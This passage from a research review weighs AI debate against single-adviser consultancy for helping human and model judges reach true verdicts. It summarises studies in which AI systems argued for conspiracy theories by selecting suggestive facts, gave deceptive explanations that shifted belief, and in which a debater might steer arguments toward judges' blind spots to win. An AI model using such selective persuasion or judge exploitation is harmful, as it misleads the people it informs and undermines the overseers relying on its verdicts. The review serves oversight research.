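Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most participants to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of which were right. The table shows how often people reached the right verdict in each experiment, and how reliable the AI has to be for hearing one side to work as well as hearing both.

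| | One side, AI right | One side, AI wrong | Both sides, AI right | Both sides, AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 83.9% | 37.4% | 70.1% | 70.1% | 70% |
| Si and colleagues | 87% | 35% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| Palod and colleagues | 74.0% | 42.0% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 64% |

In Rahman and colleagues' debates, the AI had no answer of its own, so both columns have the same figure. The break-even points are close to each other even though the tasks were very different. ChatGPT, at 78%, was well above the break-even point for its task, and by these figures, showing both sides would have lowered readers' accuracy by about 6 points.

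All three estimates come from small experiments. Si and colleagues had 16 people in each group, and Palod and colleagues had 25. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people reached the right verdict about as often with two-sided explanations (60.4%) as with one-sided explanations (58.3%) or the model's raw reasoning (60.4%). People accepted wrong answers less often with two-sided explanations (47%) than with one-sided ones (58%), but with about 100 such judgments per group, even this larger difference could be due to chance.

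Showing people an alternative answer may not be enough to help them when their adviser is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

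Another option is to give judges the evidence without anyone's argument. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read Wikipedia passages were about as accurate overall as people who read ChatGPT's explanation (73% against 74%), and were right 54% of the time on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. They took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read the explanation.

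*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for people checking sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The researchers accepted an AI fact-checker's verdict when the AI was confident and passed the other sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Showing people the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, people and the AI together reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

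The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, so a short experiment can overstate it. But the result still supports letting debate judges open the sources, which Rahman and colleagues did not allow.

A critic who is free to agree may avoid much of the drawback of hearing both sides. In the three pairs of models where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, adding such a critic lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Unlike the second explanation in the other experiments, the critic's response didn't have to include invented objections when the answer was right.

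The critic's first message produced the whole gain. Rebuttals changed few verdicts, and on the programming problems a second independent adviser did not help as much as a critic. These problems had checkable answers, however. On a contested claim, a critic with the same blind spots as the adviser would agree with its mistakes, and the judge would hear both support the wrong answer.

### One persuader with no opponent

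Most of these experiments used questions that people had little reason to care about. Conspiracy theories are closer to the beliefs that debate is supposed to correct. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations correct beliefs but don't make people better at spotting new misinformation on their own. Still, if one honest adviser can reduce belief in a conspiracy theory, giving the theory its own advocate seems counterproductive.

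The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments.

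| | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, arguing for the truth was no more persuasive than arguing against it until the researchers told the model to be accurate. But the AI that argued against a theory produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for the AI that argued in favor.

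In a fourth experiment, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 both raised and lowered people's belief in a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. An adviser's reliability therefore depends on the model and its instructions, and a judge may not know either.

People's impressions of the AI were a poor guide to its honesty. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it, though ratings across all four experiments favored the AI that argued against it. Checking individual statements wouldn't have been enough either. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate statements, the standard model still raised belief by 11.5 points. It did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. An opponent could supply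 that context, which is a good reason to have one even when an adviser says nothing false.

There is some evidence that a reply can correct the effect of a misleading argument. After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A debater is unlikely to do as well, because no trustworthy source tells the judge which side was misleading.

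Participants in these experiments started out unsure, so the results provide little evidence about how easily an AI could talk a committed believer out of a theory or a committed skeptic into one. Participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while political identification had no reliable effect. This fits the idea that wrong advisers misled mainstream judges more in the COVID-19 experiment because those judges deferred more to the adviser.

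A misleading adviser can change people's beliefs without a conversation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), people rated headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and rated them again. A deceptive verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. A deceptive verdict lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

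Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. This may partly be because an honest explanation often confirms what the reader already thinks, which leaves less to change. The model was GPT-3, which is far weaker than current systems, so the size of the effect may differ now.

People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. But deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when they didn't logically support the verdict. In a debate, an opponent could point out these gaps in logic to a judge who had missed them.

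### Catching errors and rejecting right answers

Overall accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad: accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If judges behave as they did in the COVID-19 experiment, the two procedures compare like this:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 37 of 100 | 145 of 900 |
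| Debate | 70 of 100 | 269 of 900 |

Debate catches nearly twice as many errors, but it also rejects nearly twice as many right answers. It is the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 3.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about 42 times.

When the verdicts are used to train an AI system, a high ratio is easy to defend. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But for someone deciding whether to get vaccinated, rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice, and an adviser who is right 90% of the time would be the better choice.

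That choice requires knowing how often the adviser is right. Researchers can measure this on questions with known answers, but the adviser may do worse on contested claims, particularly if the people who trained it shared a mistaken belief. An adviser who is wrong half the time is a poor model of today's assistants but a reasonable stress test for one whose reliability nobody can measure. Experimenters can cover both cases by reporting results separately for right and wrong advisers, as Rahman and colleagues did, so that readers can weight them by whatever reliability they think is realistic.

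## False beliefs about little-known science, with one judge and with panels

The results of the COVID-19 experiment are hard to interpret because the same 68 people judged all 896 sessions and their general beliefs barely predicted their answers. Carro and colleagues avoided both problems in their 2026 study by giving each judge a single session and writing claims that follow closely from a general belief. Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers also tested whether several judges do better than one.

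### Supersonic aircraft and nine other subjects

The study covers ten real developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror-image biological molecules. For each, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, along with ten pairs of specific statements.

One pair of general statements is about whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound. A specific pair is about US policy in the 1970s. In the true version, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. In the false version, the government funded exploratory research and stopped after concluding that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will naturally prefer the false version.

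The researchers recruited people through Prolific, told them not to look anything up, and kept 507 people's answers (though the published group sizes add up to 493). Each judge chose between the two general statements, then between the two specific ones, and rated their confidence in the specific answer from 0 to 100. About half began with the false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn, without knowing what the judge believed. In the supersonic debate, one side described the Concorde, a British-French passenger jet, and the other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The judge then chose between the specific statements again.

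General beliefs predicted first answers far better here than in the COVID-19 experiment. Among people who went on to read a debate, 62% of those with the true general belief initially picked the right specific statement, compared with 20% of those with the false one. This gap of 42 points was much larger than the gap of about 3 points on COVID-19. Some of the 42-point gap may come from the order of the questions, because a person who has just said that supersonic aircraft don't exist will want to answer the next question consistently.

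No outside expert checked the statements, and some are imprecise. The debater on the true side dated the US ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial service to 1976, so the "existing market" had no Concorde passengers when the ban began. Another supposedly true statement is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. Whether it is true depends on whether printed tissue and small models count as organs.

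### Debate against consultancy

The published percentages give these counts:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Harmful reversals (right to wrong) | 4 | 18 |
| Beneficial reversals (wrong to right) | 19 | 16 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

The improvement after debates is statistically significant (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests). The debate group's low starting point explains part of the improvement. But judges gave up 35% of their wrong answers and only 11% of their right ones, so they weren't switching at random.

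Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. They report a direct test between two versions of debate, but none between debate and consultancy for human judges. Calculated from their counts, final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 24 points, so chance could explain the lead. The evidence for debate is stronger when the comparison accounts for each group's starting accuracy. Accuracy rose by 16 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with consultancy, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, before any correction for multiple tests. If both groups had started at 50% and changed their answers at the observed rates, they would have ended at about 62% with debate and 49% with consultancy.

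Judges changed their answers in the same pattern as in the COVID-19 experiment. They corrected 35% of their wrong answers after debates and 41% after consultancies, a difference that could easily be chance. They abandoned 11% of their right answers after debates and 44% after consultancies (p of about 0.001). In both experiments, debate corrected mistakes about as often as an adviser who was wrong half the time, and its advantage was that judges abandoned fewer right answers. This is one of the better-supported findings about debate with opinionated people, because it held for two separate groups of judges, with different subjects and different AI models.

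Consultancy and debate differed in more than the number of sides, because consultancy judges questioned the adviser in a chat while debate judges only read. The researchers say they assigned people to subtopics at random, but don't mention whether they also assigned them to procedures at random. The consultancy group had 48 people with the true general belief and 32 with the false one.

People with the false general belief improved most after debates:

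| General belief at the start | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Debate | 29 of 47 | 33 of 47 |
| False | Debate | 9 of 45 | 20 of 45 |
| True | Consultancy | 29 of 48 | 28 of 48 |
| False | Consultancy | 12 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Debate narrowed the gap between the groups from 42 points to 26 without making the better-informed group less accurate. More than half of the people who began with the false belief still chose the wrong statement afterwards. The gain in that group was not significant after correction (p = .163), and Carro and colleagues treat the comparison between groups as descriptive.

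Confidence rose more after consultancies (from 57 to 73) than after debates (from 58 to 68), although only debates made people more accurate. Confidence after a debate was some guide to accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later joined a discussion, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for the roughly one in four whose confidence was at least 85.

### Whether a correction carries over

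A debate would be more useful if it corrected a judge's beliefs about the whole subject. To test this, the researchers had 89 other people read a debate on one pair of statements and then answer a question about another pair on the same subject. Someone who had read about US policy in the 1970s might be asked about an aircraft accident in 2000. The true statement is that the accident involved a commercial flight, and the false one is that a test flight crashed and showed that supersonic travel wasn't feasible.

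Before the debate, 50.6% chose correctly on the debated pair, and afterwards 58.4% chose correctly on the other pair. Because the questions were different, the rise doesn't measure how much anyone changed their mind. The researchers found that the final figure did not differ significantly from chance (the 95% interval was 49% to 67%).

They nevertheless write that the benefit appears to transfer, because final accuracy was 58.4%, close to the 57.6% after an ordinary debate. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points. Ordinary debate raised accuracy by 16 points, so the data can't rule out that most of the benefit disappeared on the related question. A better comparison would be with people who answered the second question without reading any debate.

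Some carry-over is still plausible. People with the false general belief went from 31% right to 48%, while those with the true belief hardly changed, as one would expect if the first group had learned the general fact. Someone who learns that the Concorde carried paying passengers can work out that the accident in 2000 probably involved a commercial flight. Disputes about vaccines or the climate seldom depend on one fact in this way. A judge who learns that hydroxychloroquine doesn't help hospital patients has learned nothing about masks, though a judge who comes to trust medical trials more might apply that trust to both questions.

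### Weaker beliefs than those about vaccines

Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects because they wanted questions with definite answers that roughly half of people would get wrong. They also cite research showing that confirmation bias depends on how familiar a person is with the subject, and they describe their study as a test of debate with weak prior beliefs.

The judges may not have held these beliefs strongly. They had to pick one of two general statements, with no option to say they didn't know, and they weren't asked how sure they were. Some of the people counted as believing that exascale computers don't exist had probably never heard of them. Even someone who did believe it would lose nothing by changing their mind, so the social motive that Kahan describes for rejecting evidence is missing.

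The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This fits their results with humans well, but people with firm views on vaccines have usually heard the information before.

Neither experiment with human judges tested firm convictions on claims that those convictions decide. The COVID-19 judges had firm convictions, but these did not decide the claims they judged. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, general beliefs mattered a great deal to the claims, but few people care about those beliefs.

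### What a majority vote can do

A panel combines the answers of several judges. If three judges each have probability *p* of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

majority accuracy = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.6, this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%. With *p* = 0.4 it gives 35.2%, so a panel of poor judges is less accurate than one of them alone. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 that as independent judges are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each is right more than half the time, and 0% if each is right less than half the time.

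Independence here means that knowing one judge is wrong about a claim doesn't help you predict whether another judge is wrong about it. Judges who share beliefs don't meet this condition. For example, judges might be right 60% of the time on average because they are right 90% of the time on half of the claims and 30% of the time on the other half, where most of them share a mistaken belief.

| Chance that each judge is right | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
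|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every claim | 60.0% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 40% on every claim | 40.0% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| 90% on half the claims, 30% on the rest | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.2% |

In the last row, adding judges lowers accuracy, although the average judge is right 60% of the time. Larger panels do a little better on the easy claims and much worse on the claims where the mistake is common. Contested claims are probably closer to the last row than the first.

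Panels can also use rules other than a simple majority. *when consensus acquits* describes one from the Mishnah, an ancient collection of Jewish law, under which a majority of one could acquit a defendant but a conviction needed a majority of two. A panel could likewise require more than a simple majority to accept an AI's answer when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. With three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, a simple majority accepts 21.6% of wrong answers and rejects 21.6% of right ones. Requiring all three to accept means that 2.7% of wrong answers are accepted, but 65.7% of right ones are rejected.

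### Panels of people

After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted their individual answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = .028). They also weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, so one person at 90 could outvote two people at 40. With weighting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards.

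These are the largest gains in the human experiments. The debate produced most of the improvement, and majority voting magnified it. Among the 216 people in the groups, 43 switched to the right answer and 15 switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points for individuals. When judges are right about half the time, each point of individual improvement should add about 1.5 points to the accuracy of a three-vote majority, and a decline would be magnified in the same way. That predicts a gain of 19.5 points for the groups, and the actual gain was 19.4.

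Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of groups that were right only from 45 to 47 out of 72, so it is too early to recommend it. A panel's makeup mattered much more. After the debate, majority votes were right in 83% of the groups in which most members had started with the true general belief and in 42% of the others.

In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes, while one of the researchers posted neutral prompts. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, a gain that was not significant after correction, and was 62.2% after the discussion. During the discussion, seven people switched from a right answer to a wrong one and six switched from wrong to right. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

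Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two language models, one arguing for each statement, but weren't told they were talking to models. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, a difference of three people.

Navajas and colleagues had reported in 2018 that even a minute of discussion in small groups improved their combined judgments, which gave some reason to expect more from discussion in Carro's groups. But the answers in the 2018 study were numbers, so people could compromise between a high guess and a low one. Carro's groups had to choose between two statements, with no middle answer. Their members had also all read the same debate and couldn't look anything up, so they had little to tell each other.

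### Panels of models

Single model judges in the same study benefited from debate much less reliably than people did. The researchers also built panels of three or seven language models, instructing each model to hold a true or false general belief. When every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion made the models conform. In panels of three, models in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, and those in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%.

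Requiring panels to agree also lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022), but the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for most of the drop.

A minority with the right general belief gave up a correct answer somewhat more often than a minority with the wrong belief adopted one (26% against 18% in panels of three). Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among identical models, which would count against the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell. But the difference could be due to chance, and it is weak evidence about people because the models in these discussions were defending instructions they had been given.

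Mixed panels did better than panels of identical models. The researchers drew the mixed panels' members from five models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gave each member a random set of demographic traits. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised the accuracy of individual answers from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), whereas in panels of seven identical models accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels had been at 61.3% before the debate, so part of their gain made up for a drop after it.

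It isn't clear that diversity of opinion caused the improvement. The panels varied the model and the demographic traits together, and models in the mixed panels were less likely to adopt a false belief when instructed to. Some members may have known the answer and told the others. Panels of seven ended no more accurate than panels of three under any of the rules tested, and the researchers did not try voting with mixed panels.

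Using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that when strong models, including versions of Gemini and Claude, scored summaries and other text, their scores correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8. Some of that agreement comes from the models being right about the same things. But if their errors correlated at 0.75, seven models would provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones, by the same correction that applies to repeated sessions with one judge.

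*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a case where voting made a shared bias worse. When the evidence on a fact-checking claim conflicts, a judge should decline to rule either way. A single model ruled for one side in 84.0% of these cases, and a majority of three models did so in 88.7%. In most cases, all three made the same mistake. The effect did not appear on a second set of claims.

### Juries and the debater who looks for blind spots

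In all of these experiments, the debaters argued fixed statements. A debater trained to win might instead steer the argument toward questions that the judge gets wrong. Irving's model of the judge addresses this danger. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy, with several people judging each debate. He expects juries to help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that voting can amplify errors when jurors share a bias.

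Suppose each juror has a blind spot covering 10% of the questions a debater could raise. To win unfairly against one juror, the debater has to steer the argument into that 10%. Against a panel, the debater needs a question that most of the jurors get wrong. If their blind spots are independent, 2.8% of questions qualify with three jurors and about 0.3% with seven. If all the jurors have the same blind spot, the figure stays at 10% however many there are. Even 0.3% may be enough for a very capable debater, because it needs only one such question and can search for it.

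Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the argument in a 2026 paper, where they call for solutions to judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to each other and whether to mix people with models. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that jurors should vote before any discussion and be chosen for their different beliefs. But they measured how panels do on typical questions, while Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the worst question a debater can find.

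UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* includes similar questions and also suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. That would stop a juror from gaining influence just by sounding certain. But it requires a record of the juror's past answers to questions whose answers are reliably known, and someone who is well calibrated about black holes may not be well calibrated about vaccines.

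### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, already combines judgments from people with opposing views on a large scale. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. At first, a majority of raters decided whether a note was published. In March 2022, the platform switched to a bridging algorithm, which publishes a note only if people with different points of view find it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

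The algorithm learns who usually disagrees from their past ratings, so nobody has to state a political party. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater *u* tends to be. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note *n* on the main line of disagreement, so their product is positive when the note suits the rater's side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is how helpful people find the note regardless of their side, and a note appears only if *i*ₙ is high.

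Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other. One note is rated helpful by 95% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller, or 78% of all raters. A second note is rated helpful by 75% of each camp. A majority vote would rank the first note higher, but the bridging algorithm would rank the second higher, because the first note's support comes from its slant. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a simpler rule with the same aim. The rule ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least, so the first note would score 10% and the second 75%.

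Debate judges could use a similar rule. One person with the true general belief and one with the false belief would read the same debate, and their verdict would count only if they agreed. At the accuracy Carro and colleagues measured after debates, and assuming independent errors, the two would agree 48% of the time and be right in 65% of those cases. Two people who both started with the false belief would agree about as often but be right in only 39% of the cases where they agreed. Two who both started with the true belief would be right in 85% of such cases, but nobody can select that pair without already knowing which belief is true.

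The rule's drawback is that it gives no verdict on many claims. *Community Notes* (2025) cites emerging evidence that published notes tend to be accurate, at least in some areas. It also cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report, which found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation never won enough agreement to appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated the algorithm to see how often it holds back helpful notes. When every rater rated every note, it held back 1.3% of the helpful ones. When the simulated raters behaved more like real ones, who rate few notes and may prefer those from their own side, it held back more than 40%.

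A missing camp causes the same problem. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a note can't be published under the rule unless people from both sides rate it, which may never happen in a small language community. The paper also raises the question of whether a single line of disagreement is enough. Someone's views on vaccines may not match their views on immigration, so an algorithm that places people by their views on immigration could wrongly treat two vaccine skeptics as opponents.

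An AI debater trained under a bridging rule could not win by telling skeptical judges that health agencies have lied to them before, because it would also need the votes of people who trust those agencies. The rule would not protect against mistakes that both camps make. People who disagree about vaccines may be equally wrong about how a trial's results apply to them, and a debater who exploited that mistake would win votes from both camps.

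## Language models given human beliefs as stand-in judges

Panels of people with opposing beliefs are slow and expensive. Rahman and colleagues spent nearly $2,000 just on the survey to find judges for their COVID-19 experiment. Training an AI system through debate could take many thousands of verdicts. A language model gives a verdict in seconds, and researchers can assign it beliefs, so two teams have tried using models in place of human judges.

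A model could stand in for people either to supervise other AI systems or to predict how people would respond to a debate. Its verdicts need to be right if it is supervising. A model used for prediction has to make the mistakes that people make, on the same claims, so one that was always right would be useless for that purpose.

### What a persona prompt contains

A persona prompt instructs a language model to answer as a person with given traits and beliefs. Rahman and colleagues wrote persona prompts from real participants' survey answers and gave them to GPT-4o. Each prompt starts with the person's age, gender, political stance, income, ethnicity, first language, education, religion and the kind of place where they grew up. It then lists 13 yes-or-no questions about COVID-19 with that person's answers. One prompt might describe a conservative 52-year-old woman from a rural area who thinks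 the virus was man-made, masks give no real protection and hydroxychloroquine works.

The rest of the prompt instructs the model to judge a debate and to question both debaters before deciding which has the more convincing case. It doesn't specify how much weight the beliefs should carry or how firmly the person holds them. Someone who slightly doubts masks and someone who lost a job over refusing to wear one would therefore have the same "no" in their prompts.

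### Higher accuracy with a persona

The table shows how often each kind of judge was right after debates on the COVID-19 claims.

| Judge | Right after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, debaters unaware of it | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, debaters aware of it | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges with humanlike personas could help supervise the most advanced AI systems. The result is odd, though, because a list of someone's opinions, often skeptical ones, shouldn't give GPT-4o any new information about COVID-19.

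A more mundane explanation is that the prompts differed in more than the persona. The judge with a persona had to treat evidence as verified only if the debater highlighted a specific point and gave the address of its source. It also had to challenge uncited claims and note them before its verdict. The judge without a persona only had to consider how well the debaters used their sources. Reliable sources were easier to find for the true side of each claim, so stricter citation rules would tend to favor the truth. Giving the same rules to a judge without a persona would show whether the persona contributed anything.

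Earlier work gives some reason to doubt that it did. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that personas often made models reason worse, even when the persona had nothing to do with the task. Models playing a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average than models playing an able-bodied one.

It is also unclear how much the debates contributed. Under the published prompts, the model gives a verdict only after the last round, so there is no verdict from before the debate to compare it with. GPT-4o's training data probably included many of the news reports and journal articles behind the claims.

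In one published debate, the judge reached the wrong verdict despite the stricter rules about evidence. The claim was that the COVID-19 virus is genetically dissimilar to coronaviruses found in pangolins, which the answer key marks as false. The debater for "true" said that the virus was only 90.32% identical to a pangolin coronavirus, compared with 96% for one from bats. The judge, playing a skeptic, asked what level of similarity virologists normally require. The debater said above 95% but cited no source, and the opponent's next reply didn't challenge the figure. The judge asked about thresholds again, got the same answer and ruled that the claim was true.

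### Agreement with people

Rahman and colleagues tested whether the personas made GPT-4o resemble people. They had it judge every claim that a person had judged and counted how often the two verdicts matched. After debates, the model agreed with people 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one.

Two judges who are usually right will often agree without resembling each other in any other way. If a person is right with probability *a* and a model with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

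expected agreement = *am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*).

If a person is right 70.1% of the time, a model is right 78.5% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will both be right 55.0% of the time and both be wrong 6.4% of the time, for a total of about 61.5%.

| After debate | Expected agreement | Observed agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona | 61.5% | 66.1% | 4.6 points |
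| GPT-4o without a persona | 58.0% | 67.9% | 9.9 points |

The persona made the model more accurate, but there is no sign that it made the model's judgments more like people's, and it may have made them less so. The person and the model were both right in (*a* + *m* + agreement − 1) / 2 of sessions, where *a* is the person's accuracy and *m* is the model's. Without a persona, that is 53.9% of sessions. They also agreed in another 14.0%, where both were wrong. People were wrong in 29.9% of sessions, so the model repeated about 47% of their mistakes. With a persona, it repeated only about 29%, which makes it a poor guide to which arguments will mislead people.

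The calculation assumes that the accuracy and agreement figures come from the same sessions. It also uses the accuracy of the judges whose personas the debaters knew, but it is unclear from the published agreement figures which persona judges they cover. Using an accuracy of 77.3% instead lowers the expected agreement only to 61.0%. With 448 sessions, each observed figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the apparent loss of resemblance could be due to chance.

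Independence is the least realistic assumption, because some claims are harder than others for everyone. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of the easy half of the claims and 50% of the hard half. They agree 66% of the time, although the formula predicts 58% from their average accuracy of 70%. Shared difficulty could therefore account for most of the extra agreement, even without a persona.

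After consultancies, personas did raise the model's agreement with people, from 52.2% to 64.7%. Accuracy alone can't explain this, because people were right in 60.0% of consultancies, so a model that was always right would have agreed with them only 60% of the time. The model with a persona must have shared some of their errors.

The model may have done so just by being easier to persuade. People ended up siding with the adviser in 73% of consultancies. A model that sided with the adviser 82% of the time, regardless of whom it was imitating, would agree with people in 0.73 × 0.82 + 0.27 × 0.18, or about 65%, of sessions. It would agree with mainstream judges 68% of the time and skeptical judges 61%, because mainstream judges followed the adviser more often. The observed agreement rates were 67.4% and 62.0%.

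The fit doesn't prove that this is what happened, but a simple test could rule it out. Researchers could give the model the persona of a different participant, chosen at random. If agreement stayed at about 65%, the details of each person's beliefs would add nothing.

### Models assigned a true or false belief

Carro and colleagues (2026) recorded models' answers before and after a debate. They used the same claims about little-known science that they gave to people, and tried several ways of giving the models a general belief.

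The simplest was a sentence in the model's standing instructions, such as that humans have not been able to build reliable supersonic aircraft, followed by an order to respond authentically from that perspective. For three small open models, the researchers sometimes added a religion, race, gender, disability status and party. They also tried persona capping, which alters a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They had each model answer 50 science questions in character, using three descriptions of each character, and compared its average activations with those from its ordinary answers. The difference gives a direction **v**, scaled to length 1. While the model is judging, the procedure changes its activations **h** at eight layers:

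**h** ← **h** − **v** × min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0).

The product **h**·**v** measures how far the model is "in character", and τ is its minimum. If the product is 1 and τ is 3, the procedure adds 2**v** to raise the product to 3. If the product is already 5, nothing changes.

Persona capping alone worked badly. With it, the open models gave the specific answer that matched the intended belief 58.0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the one-sentence instruction and 79.0% for all the methods together. The choice of characters may partly explain this. Those meant to hold true beliefs included a physicist and an astronomer, while those meant to hold false ones included a religious conservative and a pessimistic artist, and being religious or pessimistic doesn't imply any particular belief about whether exascale computers exist.

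The table shows the percentage of correct answers that people and larger commercial models gave before and after a debate. The models received the one-sentence instruction.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True general belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (own beliefs) | – | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
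| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

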